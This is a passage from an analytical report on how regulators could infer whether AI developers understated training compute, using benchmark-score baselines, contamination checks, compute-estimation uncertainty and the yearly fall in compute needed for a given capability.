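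Zhang and colleagues had good reasons not to draw the curve through the single best model at each level. The best of 200 attempts will usually beat the best of 10 even when the method is the same, so a line through the maximums would rise wherever many people had fine-tuned the same base model. It would also follow outliers. One model built on Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on a set of reasoning puzzles and 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next best models with the same base reached 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause. They point out that other developers usually reproduce a real improvement, whereas an isolated spike may come from leaked questions or training for the test.

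To test whether the boundary lasts, they divided the newer leaderboard's models into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025. They fitted the curve to one period and counted how many models in the next exceeded it.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10^24 FLOP | Did the curve hold in the next period? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge and reasoning | 56.3% | Yes |
| GPQA | Very hard science questions | 42.4% | Yes |
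| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 70.0% | Yes |
| MUSR | Multi-step reasoning about stories | 53.5% | Yes |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 82.8% | Less well at first |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 53.9% | No, it kept rising |

"Yes" means that the share of models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. That is a good result for planning a training run, but for an inspector it matters that the share above the curve could still double, from 2% to 4%. Accounting for compute also improved the predictions less than one might expect. The S-curve's average coverage error on later models was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

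Each period after the first lasts only three months, so the models that Zhang and colleagues tested themselves are a tougher check. These include the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss families, which appeared after the leaderboard closed. The old boundaries still lay above nearly all of the best scores, except on MATH Level 5. Some of these newer models can reason at length, but Zhang and colleagues tested them with the leaderboard's standard procedure and did not report their scatter separately.

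Mertens and colleagues' period effects are consistent with this stability. On MMLU-Pro, shared progress was worth a factor of about 7.5 after the first period, which ended in September 2023, with no further gain between the second period and the third. Gains in mathematics were much larger. In another fit by Zhang and colleagues, the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the earliest and latest dates in the data, compared with a rise from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro.

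Among the closed frontier models with available compute figures, scores on GPQA Diamond clearly rose with compute. Scores on MATH Level 5 and on a mock version of AIME, an American mathematics contest, showed no such pattern, so an inspector could not infer a frontier model's compute from either of those tests.

### Checking one test against another

A score above the boundary might come from contamination, and Zhang and colleagues tried a check for it that does not use compute figures. If scores on two benchmarks both follow S-curves in compute, their log-odds should lie on a straight line when plotted against each other. They compared AIME 2025, whose questions became public on 6 February 2025, with MATH-500, an older set of problems:

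log-odds(AIME 2025) = α + β × log-odds(MATH-500) + γ × (1 if the model came out after AIME 2025, otherwise 0)

Every model in the comparison is newer than MATH-500 and could have trained on its questions, but only the later models could have trained on the AIME questions. If they did, they should do better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict, and γ should be positive.

Across 90 models γ was positive, but a shift at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time if there were no real difference (p = 0.15). Zhang and colleagues found no clear sign of inflated scores, though they can't rule out a modest effect. Because the check compares two groups of models, it could miss a single contaminated model in the later group. Even a clearly positive γ would not have shown that scores were inflated, because newer models might have become better at AIME-style problems.

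### What an inspector gains from a boundary

About half of all models with no hidden compute or distillation score above the average for their training compute, so a model's residual from that average means little without knowing how widely scores vary. The 98th-percentile boundary already accounts for this variation. A model above it scores higher than 98% of the reference models with the same compute, including those whose makers had excellent data or fine-tuned with great skill. This comparison doesn't require scores to follow a normal distribution.

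Combining the two studies gives a rough illustration. At 10^24 FLOP, Mertens and colleagues' coefficients for their last period predict an MMLU-Pro score, not corrected for guessing, of about 35% for a typical Meta model and 54% for a typical Microsoft one. Measured from the Meta average, the typical Microsoft model has a compute factor of 13 and would attract suspicion. But its score is just below the boundary for that amount of compute, which is 56%.

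Keeping a boundary up to date also takes fairly little testing. Zhang and colleagues recovered nearly the same curves by testing a well-chosen subset of models, using about 20% of the full evaluation budget, or 5% for GPQA and MUSR. However, only one model in fifty should exceed the boundary, so locating it directly at a given level of compute takes far more than fifty models. Few compute figures are published for models above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the boundary there depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

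A boundary set high enough to avoid flagging efficient developers can also miss dishonest ones whose methods are ordinary. On the same rough figures, a developer with Meta's typical efficiency could train a model with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, declare 10^24, and score no higher than the boundary. The developer would have concealed about 94% of its compute and kept a model above the EU threshold off the regulator's list.

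## Baselines that rest on developers' own compute figures

A baseline needs a compute figure for every reference model, and most of those figures come from developers. A regulator who checks one company's declaration against such a baseline therefore trusts other companies' figures, and often the same company's figures for its earlier models.

### Where the figures come from

Mertens and colleagues got each model's parameter count from the Open LLM Leaderboard, but not its number of training tokens. They looked for token counts in model cards, the descriptions that developers post with downloadable models, and then in the papers accompanying the releases. The count for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, for example, comes from Alibaba's own paper. Mertens and colleagues also consulted third-party lists, but because those lists often contain speculation, they went back to what the developers had published.

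The outside estimates for the 16 closed models come from the website LifeArchitect.ai, and Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates are very uncertain. Their broad findings held up when they reran the analysis without those models. But the rerun can't test whether developers' token counts are accurate, because it removes the outside estimates and keeps the developers' own figures.

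A single guess can greatly change a model's result. The MIT data list OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, while Epoch AI lists it at 6.4 × 10^25, about 60 times less. With Epoch AI's figure and the same baseline, the model's compute factor would rise from a quarter to about 15, three times the limit used to flag Heron.

*Estimation* explains that Epoch AI's model database uses the developer's compute figure if one was reported. Otherwise, Epoch AI estimates compute from parameters and tokens or from hardware use. It also grades its confidence in each entry, expecting a "Confident" figure to be within a factor of 3 of the truth 90% of the time, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "Speculative" one within a factor of about 31. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* warns that speculative figures may rest on leaks or partial information about hardware.

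Some entries rest on very little evidence. For Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, Epoch AI started with a press report that training had cost less than €20 million, used a rental price of €1.90 per chip-hour, and assumed that the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed. The result was 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU threshold. Assuming 25% of peak speed would have put it just below. For GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, the parameter count is an unsourced guess by a third party.

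### Compute inferred from benchmark scores

When other information is scarce, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from benchmark scores. It inverts a fitted S-curve for each benchmark to get a compute estimate, then takes the median. Epoch AI's 2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes such estimates for Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its figure for GPT-4.5 also appears to have been inferred this way.

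Epoch AI chose these compute figures to match each model's scores, so using them in a baseline would make the check circular. Each model would fall close to the line whatever its true compute, and the baseline would look more precise than it is.

Epoch AI tells researchers to exclude such entries from any analysis of benchmarks and compute, and its database has a field for the estimation method that they can filter by. It seems to have followed this rule in its own comparison of compute with GPQA Diamond scores, where it left the compute of Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro blank.

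The MIT study also seems to have avoided the problem, because Mertens and colleagues took scores and dataset sizes from Epoch AI and calculated compute themselves. But they don't explain how LifeArchitect.ai reached its estimates. Anyone who guesses that a closed model must be large because it performs well makes the same circular inference informally.

Epoch AI tested its method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the rest. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The method overestimated DeepSeek-V2's compute by a factor of 4.6. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen 2.5 72B, whose actual compute of 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP is below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

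A factor of 2.2 is fairly accurate given how much models with equal compute differ, probably because Epoch AI used only a few well-known reference models that were at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. But the compute figures it tested the method against also came largely from details that developers published. The factor measures how well the method reproduces those details, and it would be the same if all the developers had understated their compute by the same proportion.

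### What false declarations do to the baseline

Suppose every developer of a reference model declares a tenth of its true compute. On the invented baseline, a typical model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP scores 60, but its developer declares only 3 × 10^24. A baseline fitted to these declarations therefore predicts 60 at 3 × 10^24, which is what Heron scored. Heron's residual is zero, even if its developer also hid nine tenths of its compute.

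The effect is smaller if only some developers understate their compute. If a third of them declare a tenth of what they used, and they are spread evenly over the range, the average of log₁₀(declared compute) falls by 1/3, and the line shifts by a factor of 10^(1/3), or about 2.2.

| Reference models declared at a tenth of their compute | Predicted score at 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Compute factor of a typical honest model | Compute factor of a typical model declared at a tenth |
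|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 1 | 10 |
| A third | 53.3 | 0.46 | 4.6 |
| All | 60 | 0.1 | 1 |

In the middle row, honest developers appear to waste half their compute. If the limit is 5, a developer that hides 90% of its compute is not flagged.

Using the median instead of the average, a common way to protect a fit from outliers, would help very little here. If models with honestly reported compute scatter with a standard deviation of a factor of 4.3, as the MIT results suggest, models with understated compute overlap with them, and the median still shifts by a factor of about 2.

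A boundary that only 2% of models exceed would be distorted more, because models with understated compute would make up most of its upper edge. Under the same assumptions, a model would have to perform as if it had nearly 100 times its declared compute to cross it, compared with 20 times if the reference models' compute were reported accurately.

No one knows how many published compute figures are false. The MIT data end in March 2025, before the EU's duties began, so developers had less reason then to keep their figures below a legal threshold. They could still gain from appearing efficient, however. Baselines built from newer models will include figures from developers who know a regulator may read them.

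### Random errors flatten the slope

Even honest mistakes in compute figures do not simply cancel out. They spread the reference models further apart along the compute axis without changing their scores, so the fitted line becomes flatter. If the errors are unrelated to the true compute,

fitted slope = true slope × V ÷ (V + E)

where V is the variance of the models' true log₁₀(compute) and E is the variance of the errors. Mertens and colleagues report that models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as those at the 5th. If log-compute follows a bell curve, V is about 0.9.

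The table uses that value and a true slope of 0.789, and assumes that every reference figure has the same Epoch AI grade. The last column is for a perfectly typical model with 100 times the average compute, whose developer reports that compute correctly.

| Grade of the reference figures | Fitted slope | Compute factor for a rise from 50% to 60% | Compute factor of an honest, typical large model |
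|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 0.79 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Confident | 0.72 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Likely | 0.56 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| Speculative | 0.41 | 9.7 | 70 |

If all the reference figures were "Likely", a limit of 5 would flag the large model only because of errors in other models' compute figures. A line that is too flat predicts too low a score at the top of the range, and dividing by its shallow slope then inflates the difference between the actual and predicted scores.

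In real datasets, the unreliable compute figures are concentrated among the largest closed models. In the MIT study, the slope for larger models was less than half the slope for smaller ones, and OpenAI's, Anthropic's and xAI's models were all in the larger group. Poor compute estimates may therefore account for some of the difference. Researchers can correct the slope if they know how large the errors are, and they can use Epoch AI's grades as a rough starting point for estimating them.

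### Who reports compute

Epoch AI's *Records* gives training compute for only 1,429 of 3,731 models (38%), so many models never enter a baseline. Disclosure has also worsened recently. The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades AI companies on what they reveal, and its average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* describes the entire industry as "systemically opaque" about training compute.

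Developers disclose the least about their most capable models. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* notes that parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times are no longer public for several of the most resource-intensive systems, including OpenAI's. A baseline at that level therefore relies mostly on data from the companies that still publish. If the companies that don't publish are also the most efficient, their models will have large positive residuals even without hidden compute or distillation.

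The sample of small models is biased in a different way. Epoch AI points out that models with less compute are less likely to meet its criteria for notability or to have public documentation. The small models that do are probably unusually good for their size, which would raise the lower end of the line and flatten it further. This bias should affect the MIT data less, since they come mainly from a leaderboard with thousands of mostly obscure models.

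### Comparing two estimates from one developer

Erben and colleagues propose that developers calculate compute twice, once from parameters and tokens and once from chip use, so that regulators can compare the results. They cite earlier research in which the two methods differed by at most a factor of 2, and they would treat a gap of more than a factor of 10 as evidence of non-compliance.

That leaves a wide range of gaps that are too large to be ordinary error but too small to count as evidence. A developer could declare 9 × 10^24 FLOP based on the model's parameters while the developer's chip records implied 5 × 10^25. The two figures differ by a factor of less than 6, but they are on opposite sides of the EU threshold.

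Meta's models show how closely two compute estimates agree when a developer reports its figures honestly. For Llama 2 70B, Epoch AI calculated 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP from chip-hours and 8.4 × 10^23 from parameters and tokens. For Llama 3 70B, the same methods gave 9.8 × 10^24 and 6.3 × 10^24, a factor of 1.6 apart, and Epoch AI recorded a value between them. For the Llama 3 chip-hour estimate, it had to guess how close to peak speed the chips had run.

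Outsiders can seldom make this comparison without such guesses, because Epoch AI has chip counts for 860 models but measured utilisation (the fraction of peak speed achieved) for only 63. EU regulators can request the missing information.

The comparison works if the developer falsifies only one set of numbers. Suppose Heron's developer used 3 × 10^25 FLOP on chips that ran at 40% of their peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. This takes about 21 million chip-hours. If the developer reports those hours honestly but declares a tenth of the compute, the chips appear to have run at 4% of their peak. The usual range is 20 to 60%, according to Erben and colleagues, so the declaration looks wrong.

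But the developer could also report a tenth of the hours, and then the two estimates would agree. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't detect fraudulent reporting. A smaller lie might not require false hours. If the chips ran at 60% of peak speed, the developer could declare a third of the compute while reporting the true hours. The implied speed would be 20% of peak, which is still within the usual range.

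The regulator could make a third estimate of compute from the energy use reported in the developer's technical documentation or environmental reports. A developer that gave false compute figures would have to keep them consistent with documents written for other purposes. Cloud companies' records are more independent, but they only give an upper limit on the size of a training run, and they are less useful when the cloud company and the developer belong to the same corporate group.

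### Reference models with known compute

Fully open models provide better anchors because outsiders can inspect the training. The training text, code and intermediate model versions are public for Pythia (from the research group EleutherAI), OLMo (from the Allen Institute for AI) and Marin (a project that began at Stanford). Anyone with enough chips can repeat part of the training and check whether it leads from one intermediate version to the next.

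The Pythia, OLMo and Marin models are fairly small. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which comes to 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The 2025 OLMo and Marin models with 32 billion parameters were trained on roughly 6 trillion tokens, which comes to about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or around an eighth of the EU threshold.

Above that level, even the well-documented baselines rely on the developer's own figures. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, at 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25, have published parameter and token counts, but outsiders cannot repeat the training. The largest figure on Epoch AI's 2025 list is 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 3, nearly 400 times the compute of the open 32-billion-parameter models.

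An inspecting body could also train reference models itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $7 million, though judging by the press figure for Mistral Large, it could be closer to €20 million. Adding smaller models at 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP would raise the cost by about a tenth. At the lower price, a model on the scale of Grok 3 would cost more than $300 million, excluding staff.

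The inspector would know exactly how much compute these models used, but the models' scores would depend on the inspector's skill at training them. A public team with an ordinary training method would produce a low baseline, which would make competent companies look suspicious. A handful of models from one team also couldn't show how much results vary among honest developers.

Testing a developer's claimed efficiency directly might be more useful. If Heron's developer says its method needs only a tenth of the usual compute, an inspector could train one small model by that method and another by a standard one. At 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a thousandth of Heron's declared compute, each run would cost about $2,000. Models of that size do little better than guessing on many benchmarks, so the inspector would have to compare their loss on the same text. The test would miss any advantage that appears only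 in larger models, and the developer would have to hand over its code and training data.

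## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

Even a baseline built entirely from accurate compute figures goes out of date as developers' methods and data improve. Drift is the change over time in the compute needed for a given capability. If that compute falls by a factor of g each year, then an ordinary model released t years after the reference models has

compute factor = g^t

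even if its developer declared every operation. At g = 3, an honest, average model looks after one year as if it had three times its declared compute behind it, and after two years nine times.

Nearly everyone who has measured how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls has found that it falls quickly, but the central estimates range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year. These estimates come from different kinds of study, so an inspector can't simply take the middle one.

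### Estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives the standard historical figure. It estimates that the compute needed to pre-train a model to a given capability fell threefold a year from 2012 to 2023, halving about every eight months and falling by a factor of about 22,000 overall. The calculation assumes that all companies had equally good methods at any given date. A coauthor of the paper, writing in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), calls that assumption "clearly false". He cites an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that it could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

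Ho and colleagues made a newer estimate in December 2025 from the straight line that relates their capability scale to compute. Its slope is k, and better methods raise its constant. They first measured k within families of models that shared one training recipe, so that only compute differed. They then tracked how fast the constant rose among the most capable models of each date. The average k was 0.168 and the constant rose by 0.297 a year, which gives

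yearly factor = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The uncertainty runs from 1 to 50, and much of it comes from k. Only three model families had enough data to estimate k (the first Llama models, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each). A smaller k raises the estimated drift in two ways. Dividing by it gives a larger exponent, and it means attributing less of the past improvement to growing compute and more to better methods. With Llama 2's k of 0.20, the constant rises by 0.26 a year and drift is about 4-fold. With Llama 3.1's k of 0.12, the constant rises by 0.40 a year and drift is about 20-fold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

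An inspector can avoid part of this problem by correcting for drift before converting to compute. On the capability scale, the yearly gains of 0.26 and 0.40 differ by a factor of only 1.5. Subtracting the gain from a model's residual and then converting the remainder to compute gives a smaller error than converting first and dividing by 4 or by 20. Some error remains because the full range for the yearly gain is about 0.1 to 0.5.

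Mertens and colleagues measured the average model rather than the best one. They found a 7.5-fold shared gain on MMLU-Pro between periods whose midpoints are about 19 months apart, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. On MATH Level 5 the gain was 11-fold, or about 4.4-fold a year. But a yearly average describes the MMLU-Pro result poorly, because none of the gain came after the second period.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The author chose several score levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level, the author fitted a line through the first model to reach it and every later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. An average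 weighted by the author's own judgement of each line gives a 57-fold fall. The author forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

The individual trend lines show the compute needed for a given capability falling between 2-fold and almost 30,000-fold a year. The steepest line starts with xAI's Grok 3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about a week later, reached the same level with far less estimated compute, but a week is too short for training methods to have improved that much. After a critic objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B were driving the result, the author removed both, which lowered the weighted average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold.

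### Capability per parameter

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured parameters instead of compute. They define

capability density = parameters a reference model needs for the same score ÷ the model's actual parameters

*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) tested 29 open base models (models with only pre-training) on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density, or capability per parameter, reached by any of them doubled about every 3.3 months. In one of the paper's examples, MiniCPM-1-2.4B came out about four months after Mistral 7B and matched its performance with 35% of the parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months on reasoning benchmarks but finds no such trend in factual recall.

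The Densing Law could help to check a declared parameter count, but it can't be used to correct a compute baseline, because it tracks capability per parameter and training compute also depends on tokens. Xiao and colleagues always give the reference model one trillion tokens, so a developer who halves a model's parameters, doubles its training tokens and keeps its score has doubled its density while using the same compute. Developers have good reason to do this, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Density doubles every 3.5 months, or grows nearly 11-fold a year, but this doesn't by itself support the higher drift estimates.

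### Why the estimates disagree

In the MIT data, the rate of decline depends heavily on which models one follows, even within the same collection of models and on the same test. The average model needed about 3.5 times less compute each year for the same capability. Mertens and colleagues also tracked the least compute used by any model that scored at least 15% on MMLU-Pro after correction for guessing. Over the 30-month sample, that minimum fell 50-fold among the major developers, or at least 5-fold a year. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold, or at least 36-fold a year.

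The average reflects change in ordinary models, while the minimum reflects only record-holders and becomes more extreme as the number of developers grows. Searching for the lowest-compute model also picks out errors, because a model whose recorded compute is ten times too low becomes the new record, while one recorded ten times too high usually has no effect. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports that early versions of the MIRI analysis gave rates such as 200-fold because Epoch AI's database had the wrong compute figures for a few models.

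Hidden compute would also make the compute needed for a given capability appear to fall faster than it does. A developer who declares only a tenth of its compute sets a false efficiency record. If an inspector then uses a rate based on such records to correct the baseline, the next false declaration becomes harder to detect.

MIRI distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an existing model's capability. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best achievable performance that comes from better methods. Catch-up may well be faster, because followers know that the goal is reachable and can train on the outputs of the model that reached it first.

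Even within catch-up progress, the rate depends on which capability threshold is chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains this for image recognition. Early developers could reach an easy threshold just by using more compute, so better methods seem to have contributed little. For a hard threshold, the early methods might have needed an enormous amount of compute, so better methods seem to have contributed nearly everything.

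Ho and colleagues reran their own analysis with different designs, and the results cover much of the range in the literature.

| Design | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|
| Most capable models, k from three Llama families, distilled models dropped | 6-fold |
| The same, with distilled models kept | 5-fold |
| Models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models | 9-fold |
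| Most capable models, k from all models with known compute | 2.7-fold |
| Successively cheaper models at a fixed capability | 10-fold (median; range 2 to 400) |
| One regression on compute and release date together | 20-fold |

Keeping or dropping distilled models makes little difference here. One likely reason is that the sample without distilled models probably still contains some, since developers often don't say whether they distilled a model. The MIRI author objects to dropping distilled models, because existing models will in practice help to train later ones. That is sensible for a forecast of how fast capabilities spread, but if an inspector wants to detect undisclosed distillation, a drift correction that includes distillation removes part of the evidence.

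The fixed-capability design is the noisiest. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, the compute needed for that performance fell fivefold in one month, a rate of more than 200 million-fold a year.

The choice of tests also affects the estimate. The MIRI author concedes that the index relies heavily on recent benchmarks and on tool-use tasks, which hardly anyone trained for two years earlier. Some of the apparent progress on any popular benchmark also comes from preparing for the test. Reasoning training, which most of the compute figures leave out, makes recent models look more efficient. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with about a tenth of the training compute, but it did so by writing far more text before each answer.

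Estimates published in 2026 leave the rate uncertain. Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess that the compute needed for a given capability falls 10-fold a year once later training stages are included, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. It also compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Based on how scores rose with compute among OpenAI's other non-reasoning models, that difference implies a fall of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

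*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three figures: the eight-month halving time, about 4-fold a year from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and a 3-fold annual gain inferred from falling prices. Their apparent agreement is limited evidence because Amodei's figure is a guess and the price-based figure concerns the cost of running models, not of training them.

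The 3.5-fold rate from the MIT data is the closest match for a baseline drawn through average models, because it describes them too. Rates of 16-fold or 60-fold describe the model that needs the least compute at each capability level, so they would correct an ordinary model far too much. However, the MIT sample ends in March 2025 and has no reasoning models, so the rate for today's average model could be higher.

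### Gains that grow with scale

A single yearly rate also assumes that better methods help small and large models equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) challenge this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by breaking modern training methods into their components.

They mainly used ablation, which means undoing one improvement, training the model again, and measuring how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. They did this with small transformers (the design behind nearly all current language models), reversing changes such as how a model encodes word order and the rule for adjusting its parameters. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Combined with the switch to transformers from an older design, the LSTM, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the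 separate gains predicts 21.7. Improvements can overlap, so multiplying separate causes, as in Heron's case, may overstate their combined effect. Even with other researchers' estimates for sparse architectures, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens, the total reduction was less than a factor of 100.

Much of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues varied model size, training LSTMs and transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high target loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. In the power law for loss, the exponent γ was 0.093 for modern transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so the transformer's advantage grows with compute. Without the later improvements, the transformer's γ was 0.089, so those improvements hardly changed the exponent.

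The total gain in compute efficiency since 2012 is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year, when extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the estimated training compute of a typical notable model in 2023. On a log scale, 88% of that gain comes from the transformer and a better division of compute between parameters and tokens, and the value of both changes depends on how much compute is used. On this account, much of the apparently steady progress in methods came from developers using a few good methods with more and more compute.

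The measured rate therefore depends on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. The efficiency advantage of these models over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold, so there is no drift relative to ordinary transformers. An inspector's reference models are recent transformers, which suggests a slower drift than the historical rates. But the study stops at 2023 and did not test better data or later training stages.

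The extrapolation is also very long, from runs mostly below 10^18 FLOP to more than 10^22. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter gives a total anywhere from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, even when the curve must still match the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP.

Some evidence points against scale dependence. *Algorithmic progress in language models* allowed for changing exponents and judged their contribution negligible, and the MIT study found no significant change in slope between 2022 and 2025. Ho and colleagues wanted to test this directly but had too few frontier models at widely different levels of compute. Epoch AI considers scale dependence important but doubts that it explains everything, since capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute. Better data seems a more likely cause of those recent gains.

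### One correction at 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP

The division of compute between parameters and tokens shows what scale dependence would do to a drift correction. An influential rule from 2020 put most of any additional compute into more parameters. In 2022 other researchers found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the compute saved by switching to the newer rule, and it gives these values:

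| Compute used under the older rule | Compute for the same loss under the newer rule | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 2.9 × 10^21 | 3.4-fold |
| 10^24 FLOP | 5.7 × 10^22 | 18-fold |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7.7 × 10^23 | 130-fold |

Suppose an inspector's baseline consists of models trained under the older rule, and the inspector divides every compute factor by 3.4, the gain measured on small models. This correction is right for a new model that performs like an old one trained with 10^22 FLOP. But if a developer correctly declares 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP for a new model that performs like an old one trained with 10^26 FLOP, the model's compute factor is 130. The correction only reduces this to 38, so the inspector still flags the model.

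Dividing every factor by 130 makes the opposite mistake, because a small model whose developer declared only 1/38 of its compute would look normal.

Developers adopted the newer rule years ago, so a baseline of recent models already includes this gain. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the gains from newer techniques, such as reinforcement learning and better ways of scaling mixture-of-experts models, may also depend on scale. Until someone measures drift separately for small and large models, it is safest to apply a drift correction only at the scale where researchers estimated it. For the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, that requires reference models trained with about that much compute, and few exist.

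### How a baseline ages

The next table shows the compute factor of an ordinary model with no hidden compute or distillation, measured against baselines of different ages, if drift is steady and equal at all scales. The last column shows how long the factor takes to reach a limit of 5.

| Drift per year | Baseline 6 months old | 12 months old | 24 months old | Time to reach a factor of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
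| 3-fold | 1.7 | 3 | 9 | 18 months |
| 6-fold | 2.4 | 6 | 36 | 11 months |
| 16-fold | 4 | 16 | 256 | 7 months |

A baseline's age is the time since the average release date of its reference models, not since the day someone fitted it. If an inspector today fits a line with no release-date term to models released evenly over the past two years, the baseline is already a year old.

Drift alone could explain Heron's compute factor of 10 if the baseline were old enough. The baseline would have to be 25 months old if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, 15 months if it falls sixfold, and 10 months if it falls 16-fold.

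An old baseline can also put the compute estimate for a small model above the EU's legal threshold. For example, an honest developer might train a model with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a 24-month-old baseline gives an estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If it falls threefold a year, the estimate is 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold.

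Ordinary variation between models adds to the problem. The MIT results suggest that compute efficiency varies among models without hidden compute or distillation, with a standard deviation of a factor of 4.3. If so, about 13% of these models would appear to have used more than 5 times their actual compute when compared with a current baseline. With a year-old baseline, the share rises to about 36% if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold per year, and to about 55% if it falls sixfold.

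The inspector can divide by the expected drift, but the choice of rate matters as much as the baseline's age. With a 24-month-old baseline, correcting for threefold annual drift when the true rate is sixfold makes an ordinary model look anomalous by a factor of 4. Correcting for 16-fold annual drift when the true rate is threefold divides by 256 instead of 9, so a developer using ordinary methods could declare about a twenty-eighth of its compute and show no anomaly.

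Adding the release date to the regression is a simple way to try to account for better methods, and the MIT study did something similar with its three periods. But compute and methods have improved together, so the data cannot clearly separate their effects. Progress may also come in steps, in which case a steady yearly rate corrects too much in quiet periods and too little after a breakthrough.

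A compute check based on competition mathematics needs newer reference models than one based on broad knowledge, because Zhang and colleagues' boundary for competition mathematics kept rising. The safest comparison is with models released within a few months of the one under investigation. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a three-month difference in release dates changes it by a factor of only about 1.6.

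## Reasoning training and longer thinking at run time

Two models released in the same month can still be a poor comparison if only one is a reasoning model. Developers of reasoning models add a stage of reinforcement learning after pre-training and let the models write much longer answers. Both changes raise test scores a great deal without changing pre-training compute.

### Learning from answers that a program can check

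This kind of reinforcement learning needs problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a mathematics question with a known result or a programming task with tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem, called rollouts, and a program marks them. Training then makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a reasoning model of that name, gives typical details. The model made up to 128 attempts at each problem, and the training algorithm weighted each attempt by

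advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and 32 of the 128 attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the problem contributes nothing to training. Microsoft therefore trained only on problems that the model solved 10 to 80% of the time.

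A model can learn to reason without being shown worked examples of reasoning. Microsoft started from a model that had never seen any, although other developers often begin with reasoning traces from a stronger model. Training favours attempts in which the model breaks a problem into steps and catches its own mistakes, because they are right more often. These attempts tend to be long, and Microsoft raised the limit on their length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens as training went on.

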